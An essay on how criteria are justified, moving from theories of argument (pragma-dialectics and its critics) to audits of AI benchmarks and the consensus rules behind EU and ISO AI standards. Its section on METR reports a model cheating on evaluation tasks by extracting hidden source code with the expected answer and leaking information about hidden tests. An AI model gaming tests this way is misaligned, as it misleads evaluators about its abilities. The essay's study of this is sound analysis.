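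This last result suggests that an accurate history can yield a poor criterion, and so can the other approaches. A designer may have wanted something foolish, users may need help with something they shouldn't be doing, and what a thing does best may not be worth doing. To rule out such purposes, we have to judge them as well as identify them.

### Whether choosing a function brings agreement back

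The ministry, schools, universities and pupils could settle the matter by agreeing on what the examination is for. Their agreement would have a constitutive role, since examinations, unlike hearts, get their purposes from people. If everyone concerned decides to use the examination only for university admissions, that becomes its purpose.

But agreeing on a criterion would not make it sound. Suppose they also agree that neat handwriting matters, but pupils with neat handwriting turn out to do no better at university than anyone else. Handwriting is then an unsound criterion for an admissions examination, even if the agreement was unanimous. Agreement settles what the examination is for, but which criteria serve that purpose depends on facts about pupils and universities.

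A shared purpose can also be a bad one. The makers and users of thumbscrews presumably agreed on what the device was for, and a thumbscrew that caused very little pain was a poor one. Criteria derived from function measure only how well a thing does its job. They don't help us decide whether anyone ought to be doing that job, and neither does agreement between makers and users.

People can still give reasons for preferring one function to another. They might argue that it is wrong to rank pupils by speed because few jobs or courses reward it, or that universities have other ways to choose students whereas the ministry has no other way to check on schools. The first reason relies on a further criterion, that examinations should prepare pupils for later life. The regress therefore continues, but it now concerns the purposes of education rather than the qualities of examinations. This is some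 progress, because opponents can see what they disagree about. If two purposes are equally worthwhile, people can choose between them by agreement, as they can between two equally good pass marks.

### Pragma-dialectics combines function with agreement

Pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument, uses both answers. They hold that argument is for resolving differences of opinion, and they subject rules of discussion to two tests, which Harvey Siegel and John Biro set out in *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism* (2006). A rule is reasonable only if it has both problem validity, meaning that it helps to resolve the difference of opinion, and conventional validity, meaning that the parties accept it.

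For example, one of the rules is that people who put forward a view must defend it if asked. This should help to resolve disputes, and most people would accept it. A rule that every objection must be in writing might also help, but it would fail the second test if the parties found it too much trouble. A rule that discussions end with a toast might be acceptable to everyone but fail the first test, because it wouldn't help to resolve disputes.

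The combination seems to overcome a weakness in each answer. The first test rules out useless conventions that people happen to like, and the second prevents a theorist from imposing rules on everybody else. But the function that van Eemeren and Grootendorst chose is itself a kind of agreement, since people resolve a difference of opinion by coming to hold the same opinion. A rule passes both tests if it leads people to agree and they accept the rule, whether or not the opinion they end up with is any good.

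Their critics think argument has a different function. Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, says that a discussion should aim at justified consensus, and that a rational person takes part to gain justified beliefs and to test the ones she has. Such theories are called epistemic because they judge arguments by their contribution to knowledge. Lumer also objects that pragma-dialecticians never justify their choice of function, which is a specific case of the problem Goodwin warns about.

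Botting (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, offers a justification on their behalf. He imagines van Eemeren proposing to Lumer that they set the function aside and begin with fallacies, since both can recognise a bad argument. If every fallacy breaks a pragma-dialectical rule, that is a reason to take the rules seriously. This resembles Chisholm's particularism, with fallacies as the clear cases.

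Lumer replies that theorists don't agree on enough clear cases. They disagree about arguments from analogy, for instance, and scholars once accepted appeals to revelation that serious researchers now reject. The two sides disagree even about the gambler's fallacy. If two people agree to rely on it, Lumer says, pragma-dialecticians have to accept their reasoning as sound in that discussion, whereas epistemic theorists call it a fallacy no matter who accepts it. So theorists can't use a list of fallacies to decide which theory is right, because the theory they choose affects what goes on the list.

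### Agreeing for bad reasons

Siegel and Biro imagine two white racists discussing an election. One plans to vote for a black candidate, but only because the man reminds him of his father. The other reminds him of what they both believe about the abilities of black people, and the first changes his mind. Both accept the rules of discussion and follow them, so the outcome is reasonable under the theory, even though their prejudice is no reason to vote against anybody.

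The rules fail here because they regulate what the parties do with their shared beliefs but let them choose those beliefs. Nobody in the room would challenge the prejudice, though someone else might have.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst would answer that anyone who demands better reasons than this faces Albert's Münchhausen trilemma of regress, circle or arbitrary stop. Siegel and Biro reply that the trilemma is a problem only for people who want certainty. Suppose someone accuses a politician of approving of torture. Her evidence is that he lobbied against a ban, and her evidence for the lobbying is that he admitted it in public. She could give further evidence if somebody had a good reason to doubt the admission, but if nobody does, it isn't arbitrary to stop there.

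This is close to Michael Williams's default entitlement, and it raises the same difficulty about which doubts count. The two voters see no reason to question their view of black people, so by their own standards they may stop there. Siegel and Biro must say there is a good reason to question it, though neither voter recognises one. That is surely true, but it means that some reasons are good whether or not the people in a discussion accept them.

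Siegel and Biro add that pragma-dialecticians can't consistently deny this. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst drew on Karl Popper, who held that we can criticise theories but never support them with positive reasons. Yet they support their own theory with reasons, and presumably want readers to find those reasons good.

Another reply is to give up the claim to truth. Bart Garssen and Jan Albert van Laar, who defend pragma-dialectics, say that it is meant to test opinions only against what particular people already accept, not to bring anyone closer to the truth. This avoids the objection, but agreement then justifies much less. A board that followed the rules could say that its rubric fits what its members believe, but not that this makes the rubric sound.

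### Huss on useful advice

Botting reports Brian Huss's argument that epistemic theorists have nothing useful to say to people who reason badly. Huss's example is a group of gamblers who trust the gambler's fallacy. If a theorist tells them to use strong inferences, they will answer that they already do. She can change their minds only by showing that the fallacy conflicts with other things they accept, which is what consensus theorists advise. According to Huss, the gamblers can't aim for inferences that are strong rather than ones that merely seem strong to them, because they can't tell the two apart.

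Huss may be right about how to persuade the gamblers, but as Aikin replied, the gamblers ought to give up the inference because earlier spins don't affect later ones. Richard Feldman, another epistemic theorist, adds that Huss relies on the idea he rejects, because he says the gamblers believe their inference is justified.

If speakers may argue only from what the others accept, someone who knows more than her audience has to withdraw her claim when they won't accept her evidence, even if it is excellent. Lumer calls this a "dictatorship of the ignorant". An examiner who had followed former pupils for ten years might have to give up her criticism of the rubric because her colleagues distrusted follow-up studies. Botting agrees that this rule is too strict and would let people introduce new premises if they have no other way to argue for their view.

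### Botting on agreement over many discussions

Botting concedes that a single agreement reached under the rules may be worthless, but argues that agreement is reliable in the long run, just as eyesight is generally reliable despite occasional errors. People bring what they learned from earlier discussions to each new one, so they may notice a mistake they missed before.

Gamblers who think a fair coin has a 70% chance of landing tails after three heads in a row can test this by recording the next 100 tosses that follow three heads. They will expect about 70 tails but get about 50. A fair coin gives 60 or more tails in fewer than three of every 100 such series, so their prediction will almost certainly fail. If they trust what they saw, their beliefs now conflict, and they have a reason, independent of any outside authority, to give up the fallacy.

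Botting takes this defence from a dispute in the 1940s between the philosophers Felix Kaufmann and Ernest Nagel. Kaufmann held that scientists can judge a decision correct only by the rules of their science. Nagel objected that magic would then be as correct as physics, since magicians also follow their own rules. He gave the example of a patient whose two doctors accept the same facts but reach different conclusions by different rules. At least one set of rules must be unsuitable for the patient's illness, so it is little comfort to him that each doctor has followed his own. Kaufmann answered that magicians and scientists share a rule that predictions must be tested against experience, and that science does better by this rule.

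The answer works against magic, but it gives agreement only an evidential role. The coin would have landed tails half the time whatever the gamblers had agreed about evidence. Because they agreed to trust their eyes, they could notice their mistake. Botting seems content with this, since he describes acceptance as a reliable indicator of closeness to the truth, not as something that makes a claim true.

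His defence also requires people to keep testing their criteria against experience, and a shared prejudice can prevent that. If the two racist voters and everyone like them always vote against black candidates, they may never see one in office and so never learn that they were wrong. Similarly, a university that admits only pupils with high marks can find out how those pupils do, but not how the rejected ones would have done, so an unsound rubric could survive many rounds of honest discussion.

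Lumer doubts that Botting is defending pragma-dialectics at all. Its supporters don't claim that agreement generally leads to sound beliefs, and Garssen and van Laar deny that truth is the aim. Lumer also points out that Botting has them say disputes should end "on the basis of the better argument", a phrase Lumer never found in their work. If "better" means better at supporting a true or justified belief, the addition turns pragma-dialectics into the epistemic theory it was supposed to compete with.

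Siegel himself became more conciliatory. In *Arguing with Arguments* (2023), he distinguished several meanings of "argument" and suggested that apparently rival theories may each be largely right about a different one. He accepted that people can legitimately evaluate arguments in more than one way, but maintained that theories concerned with knowledge have priority. On this view, one could praise the two voters for settling their disagreement in an orderly way and still think the argument that settled it was bad.

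## Benchmarks for AI models

Developers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark is a kind of examination, so people can ask why its criteria are the right ones, as the student did about her essay. Benchmark designers often have better evidence for their answer than an examiners' board does. For example, if a model is supposed to repair a computer program, engineers can run the program and see whether it works.

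### What the designer of a benchmark has to choose

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of grade-school math word problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) distinguish what its designers wanted to measure (multi-step reasoning) from the task (solving the problems) and the metric (whether the model's final answer exactly matches the stored one). Another designer interested in reasoning could have chosen a different task and metric.

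A benchmark's tasks are only a sample of those the designer could have set. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics examination that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Someone also has to write the reference answers, and may get them wrong. The scoring rule determines whether an answer gets credit if it is nearly right, or right but in an unexpected form.

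A model also needs software around it, called a scaffold or harness, which controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and how much information it retains. The scaffold can affect results as much as the model does. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

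The designer still has to combine the results into a single number. A plain average gives a ten-minute repair as much weight as one that takes a day, and that weighting needs a justification as much as the relative weights of clarity and originality did.

### Construct validity and the agreement of annotators

Construct validity is how well a test measures the property people say it measures. Psychologists introduced the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it matters for AI because users care about a model's score on a mathematics benchmark only as evidence of whether the model can do mathematics well enough to file their taxes or price their insurance.

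Several kinds of evidence bear on a benchmark's construct validity. Its tasks should cover the important parts of the ability being tested, and high scores should predict good work later. Scores should also correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If models did well on a reasoning test only when they knew a lot of trivia, the test would lack discriminant validity.

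Designers often also support their tasks and answers by reporting that their annotators, the people who label or check the items, agreed. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that repeating the measurement gives the same result, but it doesn't show what they are measuring. Suppose three annotators sort restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and are instructed to count every review containing the word "bad" as unfavourable. All three will mislabel a review that says "not bad at all", and a model that correctly labels it favourable will lose a mark.

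A benchmark's designer learns more from disagreement than from agreement. If annotators with the same instructions keep giving different labels, either some of the labels are wrong or the question has no single right answer.

### How SWE-bench Verified became a yardstick

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can repair software. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a written description of a fault and the unrepaired code, which it has to fix. Hidden tests then check the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed, and others check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

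The programmers who made the original repairs also wrote the tests, which often suited only those repairs. In one problem, the program ignored a setting, and the description didn't specify whether this was a fault or what to do about it. The hidden test required the repaired program to print a warning in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion not shown to the model.

In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 Python developers who had passed a qualifying test to screen 1,699 problems from SWE-bench. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague its description was and how unfair its tests were. OpenAI kept a problem only if all three rated it below 2 on both measures. The developers flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the problems, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. From the rest, OpenAI and the benchmark's original designers assembled the 500 problems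 of SWE-bench Verified.

They also had some evidence besides the developers' opinions. The model GPT-4o solved 16% of the problems in the original set and 33.2% of those in the new one. Part of this increase could have come from choosing easier problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

The benchmark soon became standard in announcements of new models, and other organisations repeated the assurance that came with it. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on a university leaderboard, states that software engineers have validated every task as non-problematic. The research institute Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, because the projects' maintainers had accepted the original repairs and three annotators had checked each problem. Both reasons appeal to people's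 approval. A maintainer who accepts a repair approves it without considering whether the tests would also accept a different one that works equally well.

### The audits of 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's review of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

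In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name the original programmer had chosen and the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In 26 other problems, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one original repair had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

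The 82 problems make up about 16% of the full 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems. The model o3 solved those consistently, so their tests probably don't reject correct solutions. But some of those tests may accept incorrect solutions, which an audit of failures can't detect.

How did so many faults get past three annotators? Suppose that the annotators judged independently and never flagged a sound problem. About 31.7% of the problems survived the screening. If 16.4% of the survivors were flawed, flawed survivors made up about 5.2% of all the problems, and sound ones the other 26.5%. That leaves 73.5% that were flawed to begin with. For 5.2 out of every 73.5 flawed problems to get past three people, each person must miss a flaw with probability m, where

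m³ = 5.2 / 73.5 ≈ 0.07, so m ≈ 0.41.

If the annotators had erred independently, each would have had to overlook about 41% of the flawed problems, and more if they also discarded some sound ones, as OpenAI thinks they did. Their errors probably weren't independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires, because some faults are hard for anyone to spot by reading a test. The auditors had the advantage of knowing which problems a capable model kept failing. They may also have been stricter about what counts as a fault, which would explain part of the gap.

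At most 418 of the 500 problems were sound, so a model that solved all of those and none of the others would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that. A model can still solve a flawed problem if it has already been exposed to what the hidden tests require, and OpenAI found that this sometimes happened. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, it recalled a detail from a project's release notes that the tests required but the description omitted. OpenAI also used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fixes or descriptions for some problems. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean that a model had been exposed to more of the answers.

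OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents examined these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken.

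This audit also looked for tests that were too lenient, and found some. These help to explain how a model could pass 80.3% of the tasks if 30% are broken. The model fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

### Whether the auditors' standard rests on consensus

Both audits applied the standard that a correct solution should pass and an incorrect one should fail. Nobody had to vote on this standard, because it follows from the purpose of the hidden tests, which is to find out whether the model has repaired the program. The test that demanded "get_annotation" might be fair if the tests had a different purpose, such as measuring how closely a model imitates the habits of a project's programmers. But developers who announce a score on SWE-bench Verified are claiming that their model can repair software, so they can hardly defend the test on that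 ground.

Whether a solution meets the standard is also largely independent of opinion, since a repair either makes the diagram tool work or doesn't. Three annotators had accepted the test and the industry had relied on it for more than a year, but OpenAI's engineers discovered that it rejected working programs. Agreement had therefore not made the benchmark's criteria sound.

Opinion matters more when people have to decide what a model could reasonably infer from the description. Programmers routinely infer unstated requirements from the surrounding code. The AI agents could explore and run that code. The engineers, who started from the description, the tests and the original repair, were more willing to call a task broken. The agents and the engineers agreed on what was wrong in 74% of the categories that the agents had flagged. OpenAI could try to narrow the gap by giving the description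 to competent programmers who had never seen the tests and counting how many of their working repairs passed. It would still have to decide whether a task is fair if its tests reject one working repair in ten, and an agreed threshold may be as good as any other.

OpenAI has a conflict of interest because its own models are tested on the benchmark, and their scores rise if it discards the problems they fail. But it published examples that other people can run, and it reported that its own model had been exposed to some of the answers.

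### Corrections to FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Most would take a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and some would take days. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and the version released on 12 June corrected 135 and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The original had 350 problems, so the experts had missed errors in 42% of them.

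The standard behind these corrections depends even less on agreement than the standard for software does. If a problem's author made a mistake in the last line of a calculation, the reference answer is wrong, even if every reviewer accepted it. Mathematicians can prove that it is wrong, and anyone who accepted it then has to find a mistake in the proof or change their mind.

The method risked circularity because AI models helped check the answers used to grade AI models. If Epoch AI had replaced each disputed answer with the one most models gave, scores would have risen whether or not the models were right. The human review guarded against this. With that safeguard, the procedure resembles the way people first judged early thermometers by their bodily sensations and then used the thermometers to correct those sensations.

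Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose after the benchmark was corrected, but the ranking of models stayed similar. This makes sense because an answer earns one point or none, so every model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the reference answer is wrong. The uncorrected benchmark was therefore reasonable for comparing models' mathematical ability but poor for measuring how good any of them was. Its validity depended on which claim people wanted to support with it.

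Grading in mathematics sometimes takes more than checking whether an answer is right. Scientific American describes a project in which expert graders assessed proofs written by AI models. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to patch, a threshold taken from mathematical journals, which accept such papers with minor revisions. The threshold is sensible because readers want to know whether a proof would survive review, but some of the proofs were borderline, and the graders couldn't decide those by journal practice alone.

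### How to score a model that cheats

Sometimes people disagree about a score even though nobody has made an error. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, it published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026).

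METR defines cheating as raising one's score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its preliminary submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR could count such attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
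|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the middle interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. Rechecking the arithmetic wouldn't narrow the gap between the estimates.

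Each way of scoring the cheating attempts relies on an assumption. Counting them as failures suits someone who hires a model to write software, since an attempt that only finds the answer doesn't give her the software. But the model might have done the work honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there, in which case 11.3 hours understates what it can do. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were like the rest. They weren't, and METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success might suit an investigator who wants to know how well the model gets round restrictions, but finding hidden source code isn't the same skill as writing 270 hours' worth of software.

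Better experiments could settle part of this. METR could close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, which would show whether the model can do them without cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. But people would still have to decide whether a time horizon should describe what a model can do or what it does when someone gives it a job, and they want to know both.

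METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. A fixed rule prevents anyone from choosing whichever treatment gives a favourite model the best result. But it doesn't make 11.3 hours the right answer, and METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. METR judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its best rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

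### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The foundation ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a model learns something new. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. With the Provider Adapter, it keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long instead of cutting off the oldest part. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains little of the gap, because at the maximum setting the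 model scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued against the older arrangement in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. With the two settings enabled, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and sells them that way, so it thinks scores without them are a poor guide to what users will get.

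ARC Prize replies that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under identical conditions, and the foundation believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it.

A harness that erases a model's reasoning seems unfair for comparing the model with people, because a person who plays these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. But if the purpose is to compare models, letting each company use its own memory software makes it hard to tell whether the model or the software produced the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning turned off, 34 points more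 than it scored with its reasoning at maximum under the Standard harness.

Many news reports then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it did the same. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%. A shared harness helps avoid this kind of mistake, but if everyone agreed to use only the Standard harness, a customer would not have the figure she needs. ARC Prize publishes both scores with labels, so readers can pick the one that answers their question without having to agree on which is the real one.

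### Checklists for judging benchmarks

People who want better benchmarks need criteria for judging them, which is the next step in the regress. Several groups have written such criteria. An early example, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 best practices covering a benchmark's whole life cycle and found large differences in quality. Most didn't report whether differences between models were statistically significant, and most didn't make their results easy to replicate.

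Bean and colleagues describe BetterBench as bringing together best practices. That is a sensible way to start a list, though it also records what a community already approves of. Assessing 24 benchmarks against the list shows which ones follow the practices, but not whether following them leads to more valid scores. Researchers could test that by checking whether later audits found fewer broken tasks in the benchmarks that did well on the list in 2024 than in the others.

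Bean and colleagues wrote their own list after a much larger review. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing down to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each of these papers, and their findings were unfavorable.

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
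- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

The experts' answers were themselves a kind of measurement, and the review checked how reliable they were. Two people reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement came to 0.524 on a scale called Brennan–Prediger kappa, which allows for lucky matches. If a question has k possible answers and two reviewers agree on a share p of the papers, then

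kappa = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A kappa of 0.524 means that reviewers agreed about 76% of the time if a question had two possible answers, and about 64% of the time if it had four. That is moderate agreement, so the percentages above are approximate.

The lead author read 50 of the papers and all the reviewers' notes, grouped the problems he found, and drafted a list of recommendations. Several of the authors then revised it over five meetings. The eight final recommendations, each with a short checklist, include defining the phenomenon, preparing for contamination and analysing models' errors.

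The list came out of discussion among experts, and the review doesn't test whether benchmarks that follow it predict anything better. But the review gives a reason for each item, as it did with the examination that bans calculators, instead of relying on agreement alone. Sometimes the reason is a measurement. For example, the review recommends keeping some tasks secret because models did markedly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, which suggests that the models had seen the originals.

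The history of SWE-bench Verified is a rough test of some checklist items. One item is to verify the quality of every task. OpenAI had three annotators check each problem and could honestly have marked this item complete, even though about one problem in six was flawed. The advice to prepare for contamination looks better, since the benchmark used public code and models had seen some of the answers. The advice to analyse errors looks best, because the auditors found the flaws by studying problems that a model kept failing. This is only one case, but it suggests that a checklist should include a question about how designers would find out if their checks had failed.

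### Testing estimates against new tasks

Kearns, who also worked on the review, takes a statistical approach that doesn't depend on a checklist. The idea is to treat many benchmark scores as noisy signs of a few underlying abilities, as psychologists do with answers to a personality questionnaire, and to estimate those abilities from the pattern of scores. Kearns hopes that combining many measurements will reduce the effect of each benchmark's faults.

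When the standard psychological method is applied to AI models, the main "ability" it extracts is little more than the model's size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so scores on quite different benchmarks rise together. Similarly, in a study of schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size and vocabulary would rise together because both increase with age. Convergent validity therefore has to be interpreted with caution, since two benchmarks can agree closely without measuring the same skill.

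Computer scientists had tried a different method, which condenses a model's benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those, instead of the model's size, to predict its scores on new tasks. But it doesn't account for errors in the scores, and the most important of its numbers again mostly reflects size. Kearns's model combines the two methods. In it, an AI model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some error. Kearns fitted it to results from a public leaderboard, and it predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method did.

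A prediction of this kind can turn out to be wrong whatever the experts think of it, whereas most checklists can't be tested this way. But the scores that Kearns predicted are benchmark scores too. Combining benchmarks cancels out their faults only if the faults are independent, the same condition that Condorcet set for voters' errors, and contamination tends to raise scores on all public benchmarks. A company that uses models to repair its software can check more directly by recording which repairs its engineers keep and which they later undo, and seeing whether the models with higher scores did better.

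## Safety standards for AI

Safety standards are harder to check than a coding benchmark, which a company can compare with the repairs its engineers keep. The worst harms that safety standards should prevent are rare or have never happened, so a developer that goes five years without a disaster may just have been lucky. People who write these standards therefore rely heavily on agreement. They have precise rules for reaching it, and in Europe the result can have legal force. Giving everyone a fair say gives a standard legitimacy, but the standard can still fail to prevent harm.

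### What standards bodies count as consensus

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards that national bodies adopt. In the current edition of their rules, ISO/IEC (2026) use a definition of consensus from an older document, ISO/IEC Guide 2. It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The people drafting the standard must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but they don't have to reach unanimity.

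The leaders of the drafting committee decide which interests are concerned and whether an important part of them keeps up its opposition. If they decide that none does, they record the objection and proceed. Otherwise, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they may proceed if they fail, since sustained opposition is not a veto. The objectors can then appeal. A reported consensus therefore depends on the leaders' judgment about whose disagreement matters. For example, if a patients' group opposes a standard for medical software, the chair can report a consensus by treating the group as too small a part of the interests concerned.

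The committee's members usually have eight weeks to comment on a draft, and the committee has to respond to every comment. It circulates new drafts until the chair judges that there is a consensus or the committee gives up. If there is a consensus, the draft goes to all the national bodies for a 12-week vote. A body that finds the draft unacceptable has to vote against it and give technical reasons. It can't vote in favour on condition that the committee makes changes.

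A draft passes this vote if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members (countries that have signed up to work on the committee) are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO points out that the second count includes countries that took no part in developing the standard. Abstentions and negative votes without a technical comment are not counted. The table applies the rule to three invented ballots.

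| Ballot | Participating members | Other members | Support among participating members | Share of all votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 for, 9 against | 8 for, 2 against | 70% | 27.5% | Fails |
| B | 21 for, 7 against | 8 for, 2 against | 75% | 23.7% | Passes |
| C | 18 for, 10 against | 20 for, none against | 64.3% | 20.8% | Fails |

In ballot A, the draft has its two-thirds majority but fails because 11 of the 40 votes are against it, one more than the rules allow. Ballot B is the same, except that two of the participating members that voted no gave no technical reason, so their votes aren't counted and the draft passes. In ballot C, the draft fails because too few of the participating members support it, and votes from countries that didn't work on the draft can't make up the difference.

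A draft can have at most a quarter of the votes against it. If only participating members vote, it therefore needs at least three quarters in favour, which is more than the better-known two-thirds condition requires.

Habermas would have approved of ignoring objections that come without reasons, but national bodies can vote for a draft without giving a reason. A standard can therefore pass because most of them saw no cause to object, which is weaker evidence that the standard is sound than if each had tested it.

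### Who sits on the committee

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical details through their AI committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts.

Business has a large presence on the committee, but people disagree about how large. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of 143 members represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society. But in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together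 made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may be closer than they look, since an independent consultant could be counted in either group. The questionnaire results may also reflect who answered more than who belongs to the committee. Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it held no official statistics. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy, and the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) later called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

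The number of participants a group sends doesn't measure its influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. By contrast, the Commission describes the environmental organisation ECOS as apparently monitoring the work without taking an active part in technical discussions. The EU gives these organisations grants, but they still find the long meetings expensive.

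The Commission defends industry's central role by pointing out that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good reason to include engineers. But if most of them work for companies that have to pay for compliance, they may all underrate the same expensive precautions, so their agreement that a cheap test is adequate is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent experts would be. Even if the test were excellent, the people whom an AI system may harm could still complain that others decided for them how much protection they would get.

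### How a standard acquires legal force

Companies don't have to follow a European standard, but they have a strong incentive to do so once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised", and a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission states this rule in its request for the AI standards. A company that uses its own methods instead has to show that they meet the requirements.

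The first AI standard to reach this stage was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that companies that implement it will be presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires written procedures for tasks such as testing, managing data and reporting serious incidents. A company could have all these procedures and still build a system that wrongly rejects qualified applicants. The presumption would not cover the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy.

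The Commission had earlier considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could do the same job. The Commission found it unsuitable because the standard had a different objective and a fundamentally different concept of risk. The ISO/IEC process behind the standard was sound, but agreement on a standard for another purpose couldn't make it suitable for this one.

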